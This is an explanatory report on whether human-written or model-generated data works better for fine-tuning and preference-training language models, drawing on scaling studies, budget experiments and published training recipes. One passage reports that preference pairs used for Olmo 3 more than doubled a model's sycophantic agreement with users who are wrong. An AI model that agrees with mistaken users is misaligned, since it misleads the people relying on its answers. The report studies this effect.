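| Raghavendra and colleagues, 2025 | share of demonstrations and total budget | the best mix for one skill | 1 to 8 billion |
| O'Neill and colleagues | new examples or repeated passes | new data as against more training | 4 to 14 billion |
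| Aouad and colleagues | number of comparisons and prompts together | the shape of the curve without human disagreement | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Wang and colleagues, WorldPM | number of forum votes | quantity, for several kinds of test | 1.5 to 72 billion |

In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Much of the gain could have come from the greater variety of prompts.

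Most of these experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the evidence on whether larger models benefit more from additional data is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found almost the same proportional gains in models ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters. In the 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues, larger models gained more from additional examples, and in WorldPM some improvements appeared only in the larger models. A plateau in a 7-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that a much larger one would stop improving at the same point.

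## What experiments show about replacing people with models

Developers have good reason to look for a cheaper source of examples when each new human-written batch costs as much as the last and improves a model less. In late 2022 researchers began using language models to write the examples. For Self-Instruct, Wang, Kordi and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few tasks at a time from a set of 175 written by people, and had it write and answer new instructions. After filtering, they had about 52,000 instructions. In March 2023 a Stanford team used a similar method and a newer OpenAI model to generate 52,000 training examples for Alpaca for less than $500, or about a cent each. The data was not especially good, since a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples outperformed one trained on these 52,000.

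Models began to replace people in comparing answers at about the same time. In 2022, Anthropic had a model judge which of two answers better followed a list of written principles, then trained another model on those judgments, which researchers call AI feedback.

A model asked only for more examples tends to repeat itself. To vary the topics, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts for 724 subjects, nearly all those in China's official catalogue of undergraduate programmes. They fine-tuned five models on about 20,000 of these prompts with GPT-4's answers. On their main test, with GPT-4o as the judge, all five models scored higher than when trained on BELLE, a collection of 3.6 million Chinese examples. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, only three did.

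### The same budget spent on people or on models

The main advantage of synthetic data is its low price, so Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic examples bought with the same amount of money, rather than equal numbers of each. They trained three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to give helpful answers and, separately, to summarise Reddit posts.

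An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 generated the conversations for the synthetic helpfulness data. It wrote both sides, using a random persona for the user, and then wrote two answers to the last message. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. The summaries went through a similar process. Tulu often produced the same few openings whatever the persona, and cleaning removed about half of the conversations.

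Each finished pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. Using one vote per pair instead of 32 would have cut the cost to about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would have been noisier.

For human data, the researchers used existing datasets and assumed a price of $1.30 per example, based on the red-teaming project. On helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones. The researchers first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred answers in the test data. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's answer.

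On helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its improvement within a few hundred dollars, and the gains then levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, as more of its answers broke off mid-sentence. Human comparisons from HelpSteer3 made little difference at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 examples, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The experiments included no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well before $13,000.

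On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples. The win rate took about 6,000 examples ($7,800) to recover and reached only 53% after 12,000.

Combining the two sources didn't help either. The researchers divided $13,000 between them, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data, and on average no mixture clearly beat the better source alone. Human examples cost so much more that even the 99% split bought more synthetic helpfulness examples (about 12,700) than human ones (about 9,900). For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, worse than either source alone. The synthetic examples alone should have brought Llama most of the way to 72%, so adding nearly 10,000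 human examples apparently did harm.

The worst human source was the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit scores to infer which of two comments people preferred. All three models trained on it ended up worse than before. Limiting the data to four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post and pairs with a large gap in scores didn't solve the problem. Reddit scores partly reflect humour and visibility, and the models also learned to write like Reddit commenters because their training began with imitating the winning comments. WorldPM may have been able to make good use of forum votes because its models learned only to judge answers, not to write them.

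### Other explanations for the gap

The "human" examples in this experiment mostly came from people choosing between answers that models had written. The summarisation dataset dates from 2020, four years before Tulu 3, and OpenAI's models of that time wrote many of its summaries. Some of the advantage of synthetic data on this task could come from better summaries, regardless of whether people or models chose between them. A fairer test would have people and a model label the same new pairs.

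The models given small human datasets also got very little training. Every model made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so 76 human examples produced about ten updates in the imitation stage, compared with more than 1,200 for the synthetic data at the same price. Since LIMA did well with 1,000 examples, more passes might have improved the results at low budgets, but too little training could hardly explain the summarisation gap at $13,000.

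Model judges tend to favour long answers and their own output (Rao and Callison-Burch, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). A preference for length can't explain this result, because models trained on synthetic helpfulness data gave much shorter answers (82 tokens on average) than those trained on HelpSteer3 (288). A preference for text that sounds like a model's could still explain part of it. For summaries, the judge was also instructed to ignore whether the text read as if a person had written it.

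Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two members of their team, who each labelled 50 comparisons per task. The two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. The judge agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of the summaries. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but each figure could be off by 10 points because the samples were so small. A judge can also agree with people on most comparisons and still favour one training source in the rest.

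The one-cent price leaves out the human work behind the generator. Tulu 3's own fine-tuning data included conversations from OpenAssistant and examples from Aya, both written by volunteers, and a developer that downloads Tulu gets the benefit of this work for free. The experiment therefore shows that a small team can save a lot of money by starting from a model already trained on human data, but it does not show that models can do without such data.

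The generator's size makes it hard to apply the results to large developers. A single 8-billion-parameter model generated all the synthetic data, and a stronger one might have raised the point at which the gains levelled off. But a company training the strongest model available has no stronger model to generate its data.

### Using human checks to filter millions of pairs

People may be more useful for checking a model's labels than for adding examples alongside them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets, nearly all of which involved model-written prompts or answers, and used a small amount of human work to decide which ones to trust.

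Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, completing 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The total was roughly 100,000 pairs at a cost of between $8,000 and $82,000, not counting the unpaid time of researchers who helped.

In each of eight rounds, the team tested its latest reward model on pairs that people had checked and looked for unchecked pairs similar to those the model got wrong. The team added up to eight new pairs for each mistake, but only one for each pair the model got right with 90% confidence. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

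After the eight rounds, the process ran without people. The team trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it to help decide which of the remaining public pairs to keep. The finished dataset had 26 million pairs, about 260 times the number that people had checked.

The team used an early version of the collection to compare curation with adding uncurated data. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs barely raised the reward model's average score on standard tests. The score rose steadily with curation, and about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

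In a smaller experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-checked examples raised their result by 0.9 points.

In another experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by only 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. The rules let annotators use a model to check facts or run code but made them responsible for the final choice. The project was therefore paying largely for careful checking rather than for people's opinions about which answer they liked.

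This method suits questions with a clear answer much better than matters of taste. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, and language models rated about three quarters of the pairs as uncontroversial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may miss minority preferences. They also couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 to label data at scale, so automatic filtering might do better today.

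Banerjee's mixtures put human and synthetic examples into the same training set, where each human example counted once. In the Skywork project, one human-checked pair could reveal a weakness in the reward model, serve as an example for many automatic labels, and help train the model that filtered the rest. The two projects trained different kinds of model, so comparing them isn't a direct test, but the comparison suggests that the mixtures may have failed because of how they used the human data.

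Skywork's prices also affect the budget comparison. Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60 for human data, and their conclusions held throughout. At 10 cents per pair, however, the 10,000 human examples would have cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget, and human data would have done better on helpfulness for two of the three models. Ten cents is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because it collected several labels per pair, but the result clearly depends on how much checking each pair needs.

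Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting 50 cents for each human-checked pair, 5 cents for each model label guided by human examples and 1 cent for each automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 could pay for 50,000 human-checked pairs, 300,000 guided labels and a million filtered pairs. Human checking would take half the budget and cover less than 4% of the data.

### Hate-speech labels from people and from models

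Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and model labels on the same task and, in one condition, the same comments. They trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. The comments aren't instruction data, but labelling them is as subjective as many preference judgements, because annotators must distinguish hostility towards people from criticism of immigration policy.

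Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416. The researchers set aside 1,200 for evaluation, with three to six labels each, and used the other 3,800, with one label each, for training. They assigned $316 of the cost to the training labels, in proportion to the number of comments. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the collection for $28. The researchers also used Qwen3.5, an open model they ran on their own machines.

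The $316 somewhat overstates the cost of the training labels. The crowdworkers gave about 8,150 labels, at roughly 5 cents each, and more than half went into the evaluation set. By that count, the 3,800 training labels cost about $195, which is about 7 times the cost of GPT-5.2's labels for the whole collection, not 11 times.

The researchers trained classifiers from four small language models and tested them against the crowdworkers' majority view. Each score is an average over ten runs and is given as macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the hostile and non-hostile classes of comments.

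| Starting model | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | About 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels | About 25,000 Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

With equal numbers of labels, labels from GPT-5.2 and from people produced nearly the same results, except on ModernGBERT, where GPT-5.2's worked better. If a cheaper label predicts the majority equally well, it is better value. When all the comments were used, GPT-5.2's labels gave better results on three of the four models. This is plausible even though people labelled the test, because each human training label was one person's quick opinion (the crowdworkers spent about 10 seconds per label in the main round).

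However, the classifiers trained on model labels made more of their errors with high confidence. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the errors if its classifier were trained on model labels. One likely reason is that a model applies the same rule to every comment, while six people disagree about borderline cases, which leaves a classifier less certain about them.

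Both models also called comments about border control hostile more often than people did, GPT-5.2 by 49 percentage points and Qwen3.5 by 55. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much, so a developer looking only at those scores would not have noticed the problem.

GPT-5.2's labels also depended on how the question was asked. When asked for a single overall judgement, it labelled 30% of comments hostile. When asked separately whether a comment was about immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, the share fell to 22%, close to the rate among the crowdworkers. The researchers had originally split the question because people agreed so little on the single version (kappa = 0.175).

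The study covers one task in one language, and the researchers chose the 5,000 comments partly using GPT-5.2's earlier labels, which may have influenced the scores. People also remained essential for evaluation, since nobody would have known about the problem with border control without the crowdworkers' labels.

### Why models agree with each other

Models usually agree with each other more than people do. In the test by Jin and colleagues, any two models agreed on about 90% to 96% of the comparisons, compared with 77% to 80% for the students. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' labels are reliable.

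They could be right, since careful judges who make few random errors will often agree. GPT-4 also agreed with each of the three students on 79% to 89% of comparisons, which is about as often as the students agreed with one another, or more often. But a shared bias also raises agreement, just as a shared shortcut can among annotators. If five models always choose the longer answer and it is better in only half the pairs, all five are right half the time, and taking a vote among them doesn't improve accuracy.

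To measure how much independent judgement a group of models provides, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority view as correct. The number of independent votes among k judges is roughly:

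n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always make errors on the same items. The average was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On a set of preference comparisons, nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

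All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, and on those the majority view isn't necessarily right. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

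Kohli estimates that groups of people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item without tracking who gave them, so the estimate can't account for habits that one person carries from item to item. Those habits could make a real group of annotators less independent.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different developers (0.39) as between models from the same developer (0.44), and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using better models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. These findings also weaken the precaution taken in Banerjee's experiment, which used one company's model to label the training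 data and another's to judge the results.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in rubric grading. On Nvidia's HelpSteer2 ratings, four model judges had an average weighted kappa of 0.66 with each other but only 0.31 with the human labels. The three judges that were language models matched the human rating exactly 39% to 55% of the time, while always giving the same rating would have matched it 60% of the time. Noisy human labels could explain part of this, and so could a shared tendency to grade strictly, which wouldn't matter much for choosing the better of two answers. But when one judge was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong rating 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

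Developers who have people check only the items on which models disagree will therefore miss the mistakes that the models share. People also have to check a random sample of the items on which the models agree. At Kohli's error rate, a sample of 200 would contain about 18 mistakes. Three human labels for each item would cost about $30 at the rate for Hakimi's crowdworkers, which was 5 cents per label.

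## How developers changed their recipes as human data stopped scaling

Published training recipes show that developers gradually shifted work from annotators to models. Models first took over writing the answers and, in several later recipes, comparing them as well.

### Llama 2 moves from demonstrations to comparisons

When Meta began fine-tuning Llama 2, it had millions of instruction examples from public collections. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that many of these were too poor or too similar to train a good chat assistant. The model improved notably when they set the public examples aside and used several thousand better ones they had commissioned. Buying from a vendor didn't guarantee quality, however, and data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

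The researchers then compared 180 of the human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and were surprised to find that the model's were often about as good. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved more annotation effort to comparisons. A sample of 180 is small, but it was a cheap way to check whether more demonstrations were worth buying. Touvron and colleagues thought demonstrations had stopped helping because a model that only imitates also copies annotators' poor answers and can't do better than the best writers.

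For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and said how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. It needed new batches because a reward model trained on an old version's answers can quickly become less accurate on a new version's. Old comparisons therefore lose some of their value as the model improves, and the developer has to keep buying new ones.

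### Why better models make labels more expensive

Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share with a strong preference fell. The researchers attribute this to the model's progress, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Their helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when the answers were nearly equal.

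Labelling costs can rise quickly as the gap between two answers' reward scores shrinks. Under the formula that turns those scores into probabilities, if answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, each annotator has an 88% chance of preferring A, and a majority vote among three annotators will favour A 96% of the time. If the gap shrinks to half a point, each annotator's chance falls to 62%, and it takes nearly 50 annotators for the majority vote to be as reliable.

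Demonstrations become more expensive too, because a model learns little from answers that are no better than its own. Suppose writing and reviewing an answer costs $8.33, as in the earlier example of a contractor earning $25 an hour. Each useful answer costs about $10.40 when 80% of the answers are better than the model's, and about $41.70 when only 20% are, with no change in wages or writing time.

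Annotators can look for harder prompts, on which the model's answers still differ in quality, but that takes time. Meta asked its annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. It also chose to collect longer conversations, and the average comparison grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, so annotators had nearly twice as much to read.

Comparisons were still worth buying in 2023 despite these rising costs. Meta's reward models kept improving as it added data, and annotators worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the task.

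### Llama 3 learns from its own answers

A year later, Meta used models to write most of the fine-tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from annotators, and a reward model chose the best one for fine-tuning, a method known as rejection sampling.

People still compared answers, and Meta also encouraged them to improve the one they preferred by editing it or telling the model what to change. An edited answer gave Meta a ranking of three answers instead of two, and editing a decent draft is presumably quicker than writing from scratch. Meta discarded comparisons in which the two answers were similar, so it paid for some labels it never used. If half of all comparisons are near-ties, discarding them doubles the cost of each comparison kept.

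Llama 3's smaller versions became much better at coding when Meta trained them on a larger model's answers, but training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta solved this by running the code the model wrote. If a program failed, Meta gave the model the error message and had it try again, and only conversations that passed every check went into the training data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after revision. The tests gave the model information it didn't already have, and no annotator had to read the code.

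### How much of later datasets people wrote

*Tulu 3* (2024) gives an unusually detailed list of the 939,344 prompts used to fine-tune an open model. Two well-known collections of human-written conversations, No Robots and OpenAssistant, supply 16,632 of them, or 1.8%. The total human-written share is higher, because people also wrote other parts of the mixture.

The largest of these is a set of 100,000 examples from Aya. *Aya Dataset* explains that fluent speakers wrote or edited these examples, and including them raises the human share to about 12%. Another 89,982 examples come from FLAN, the collection of older academic tasks that OpenAI had compared with its own demonstrations. People produced many of the original answers in those datasets, though not as replies to a chatbot's users. Adding FLAN raises the share to about 22%.

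The mixture also includes 100,000 conversations from WildChat, in which real chatbot users wrote the prompts and GPT-4 wrote the replies. When the researchers left WildChat out, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a test of open-ended chat fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. The users weren't trying to make training data, but their requests were more varied than those a developer would be likely to invent.

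By late 2025, human-written answers had almost disappeared from a comparable open recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, fine-tuned on about 2.27 million examples. The researchers took about 8% of the prompts from WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya, but had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers, even where volunteers had already written one. People originally wrote some of the maths and coding problems too, so the human share of prompts is above 8%. WildChat alone supplied about 14% of the 2.1 million examples for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, according to a breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

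### Comparisons without annotators

The Olmo 3 team found that even a strong model's answers eventually stopped being useful to imitate. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, an open model, lowered an early version's average test score from 70.3 to 64.5. The team then paired Qwen3 32B's answers with those of a far weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, and trained Olmo to prefer the stronger model's. The average rose to 72.9. The finished model was trained on 200,000 such pairs. No person or model judged them, because the team assumed that the stronger model's answer was better.

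This shortcut may have made models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, which also trained on pairs of this kind. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the preference stage. The increase was smaller when the researchers used only pairs that a GPT model had judged. Human comparisons might have caused a similar problem, since people often like to be agreed with, but nobody had looked at these pairs and decided what they should teach.

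The last stage of training Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning, used about 105,000 prompts. For about four fifths of them, programs graded the answers by comparing a maths answer with a reference, running tests on code, or checking whether the answer followed instructions such as a word limit. The rest were general chat prompts, for which Qwen3 32B scored each answer from 0 to 1. A third of those chat prompts came from a set of college exam questions with answers by subject experts, so the developers were reusing work done for another purpose.

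*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar division for a much larger Chinese open-weight model. Rules and test cases grade whatever is easy to check. For everything else, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that need extensive human labelling. Instead, it wrote rubrics and trained the model to grade answers against them while it learned to produce answers. DeepSeek reports that this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but the description of the method doesn't give the number of annotations or identify who made them. A model that grades its own answers may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

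| Model | What people contributed | What models and programs contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons | a reward model chose among new answers |
| Llama 3 (2024) | prompts, comparisons and edits | most fine-tuning answers; tests of code |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | 12% of fine-tuning examples, or 22% with FLAN | most other answers; preference labels |
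| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | at least 8% of fine-tuning prompts | nearly all answers; preference pairs; grading |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | a "minimal set" of annotations | grading by rules, tests and the model itself |

### What closed developers don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish breakdowns like these for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how many answers people wrote, how often annotators agreed, or how much work the companies rejected. OpenAI published much of this for InstructGPT in 2022. A 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

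The open recipes are a poor guide to what companies building large models do. The Tulu and Olmo teams could use answers from GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen, but a company with the strongest model has no better one to copy. Mercor's sales show that companies building large models still buy a great deal of human work.

### The bottleneck argument

The rising cost of labels suggests an argument that human data will hold back AI progress:

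1. Better models need new human judgements.
2. As tasks get harder, those judgements take more hours from people who are harder to find.
3. Each additional judgement improves the model less.
4. Human data therefore limits how fast models can improve.

The main objection to the claim that better models need new human judgements is that some answers can be checked automatically. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, its developers continued reinforcement learning on the same prompts, from 750 steps to 2,300. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on a 2025 maths competition rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and its score on a test of precise instructions rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. It was still improving when they ran out of computing time. People had written some of the problems, but the extra training needed no new labels. But the model's score on a test of open-ended chat fell from 74.2% to 69.1%.

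Models also learn some skills without being taught them directly. Llama 2's chat model could use external tools, such as a calculator, although Meta hadn't trained it to. Such generalisation reduces the number of tasks that need their own human data, but it may not make a model reliable. For Llama 3, Meta had annotators compare and correct the model's use of tools one message at a time. Rejection sampling, which Meta used for many other skills, didn't improve the model's results on Meta's tool-use tests.

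Judging by the hourly rates and task times from recent projects, difficult tasks need scarcer people and more of their time. But developers can use the time of expensive people more selectively. To improve Llama 3's mathematics, Meta listed mathematical skills, identified those at which the model was weak, and asked people for prompts that would teach it those skills. The model wrote the worked solutions, and Meta kept those that reached the correct answer. For tool use, Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that annotators would have fewer mistakes to fix.

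The cost of each item can therefore rise while the number of items falls. Total spending on human work could go up or down, though Mercor's rapid growth suggests that it has gone up so far. Developers may be spending more because they need more human work, or simply because they find it worth buying.

The experiments on dataset size mostly support the claim of diminishing returns, and there is some evidence that extra examples can do harm. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' stories varied in features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Fine-tuning made the stories more alike, and using more examples strengthened the effect. Larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before fine-tuning, but generally less varied ones after it. The researchers largely prevented this loss of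 variety with a different training method.

Returns also diminish separately for each kind of data. A model that has stopped improving on everyday emails may still learn a lot from its first thousand examples of contract review. Tulu 3 kept improving on average up to the full mixture of 939,344 examples, which covered many skills. The Skywork project showed that the return on a label also depends on how the developer uses it.

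Even if the first three claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They would show that improvement through human data gets more expensive, but developers can pay more, and the largest ones spend several times as much on computing as the biggest data vendors earn in revenue. For human data to be the limit, developers would have to need it and be unable to get enough at a price they would pay. That is doubtful for coding and mathematics, where programs can check much of the work, but more plausible in several other areas.

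### Where people are still hard to replace

Human data is scarcest in languages that few annotators write and models handle poorly. Collecting the Aya dataset took a year and about 3,000 people, according to *Aya Model* (2024). Even for the widely spoken languages that Llama 3 supports, only 2.4% of Meta's multilingual fine-tuning examples were human annotations. Meta mostly avoided machine translation because it can sound unnatural and carry over cultural assumptions from English. It made an exception for maths problems, which use simple language.

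Keita and colleagues' method for drafting instructions in Zarma also worked for Bambara and Fulfulde, two other West African languages. In 78% to 84% of comparisons, native speakers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on machine-translated instructions. This shows that the method is better than translation, but not that it is as good as human writing. The method also needs a model that already has some ability in the language. The team tried three models in Zarma and chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ability was only basic. Human work was also essential for the automatic checker, which relied on 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and bilingual glossaries. For a language that no model can write at all, the method would produce nonsense, and people would have to write the first examples.

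In fields without checkable answers, such as legal strategy, a model judge can grade any number of attempts, but someone has to check its grades. Experts can write a rubric and test the judge on a sample, which takes much less labour than grading every attempt. Another model can't replace the experts in this test, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Long professional tasks are a problem even when the answer is fairly clear, because checking it takes a person so long. Meta considered it largely impractical to have people label examples with very long documents. The long-document examples in Llama 3's fine-tuning data averaged about 37,000 tokens of context, or roughly 28,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an annotator would need about two hours just to read one.

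Meta divided each document into shorter pieces, had a model write questions and answers about one piece, and then trained Llama 3 to answer the questions given the whole document. This works well when the answer is in a single passage, but less well for deciding whether a clause on page 10 of a contract conflicts with one on page 90. Meta also had the model summarise the pieces and write questions based on the summaries, but a summary may leave out the detail that matters, so an expert may still have to read the whole document for work like this.

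Questions of value are different because the main difficulty is learning what people want, rather than the number of hours labelling takes. A model could choose between two essays on Bumiputera privileges in Malaysia for a fraction of a cent, but the developer would learn nothing from its choice about what Malaysians want. Xu and colleagues recommend methods from survey research, such as recruiting fixed numbers of people from different groups and giving more weight to underrepresented groups. These methods cost more, as they acknowledge, but a few thousand carefully chosen people could be enough to measure how opinion divides on a particular question.
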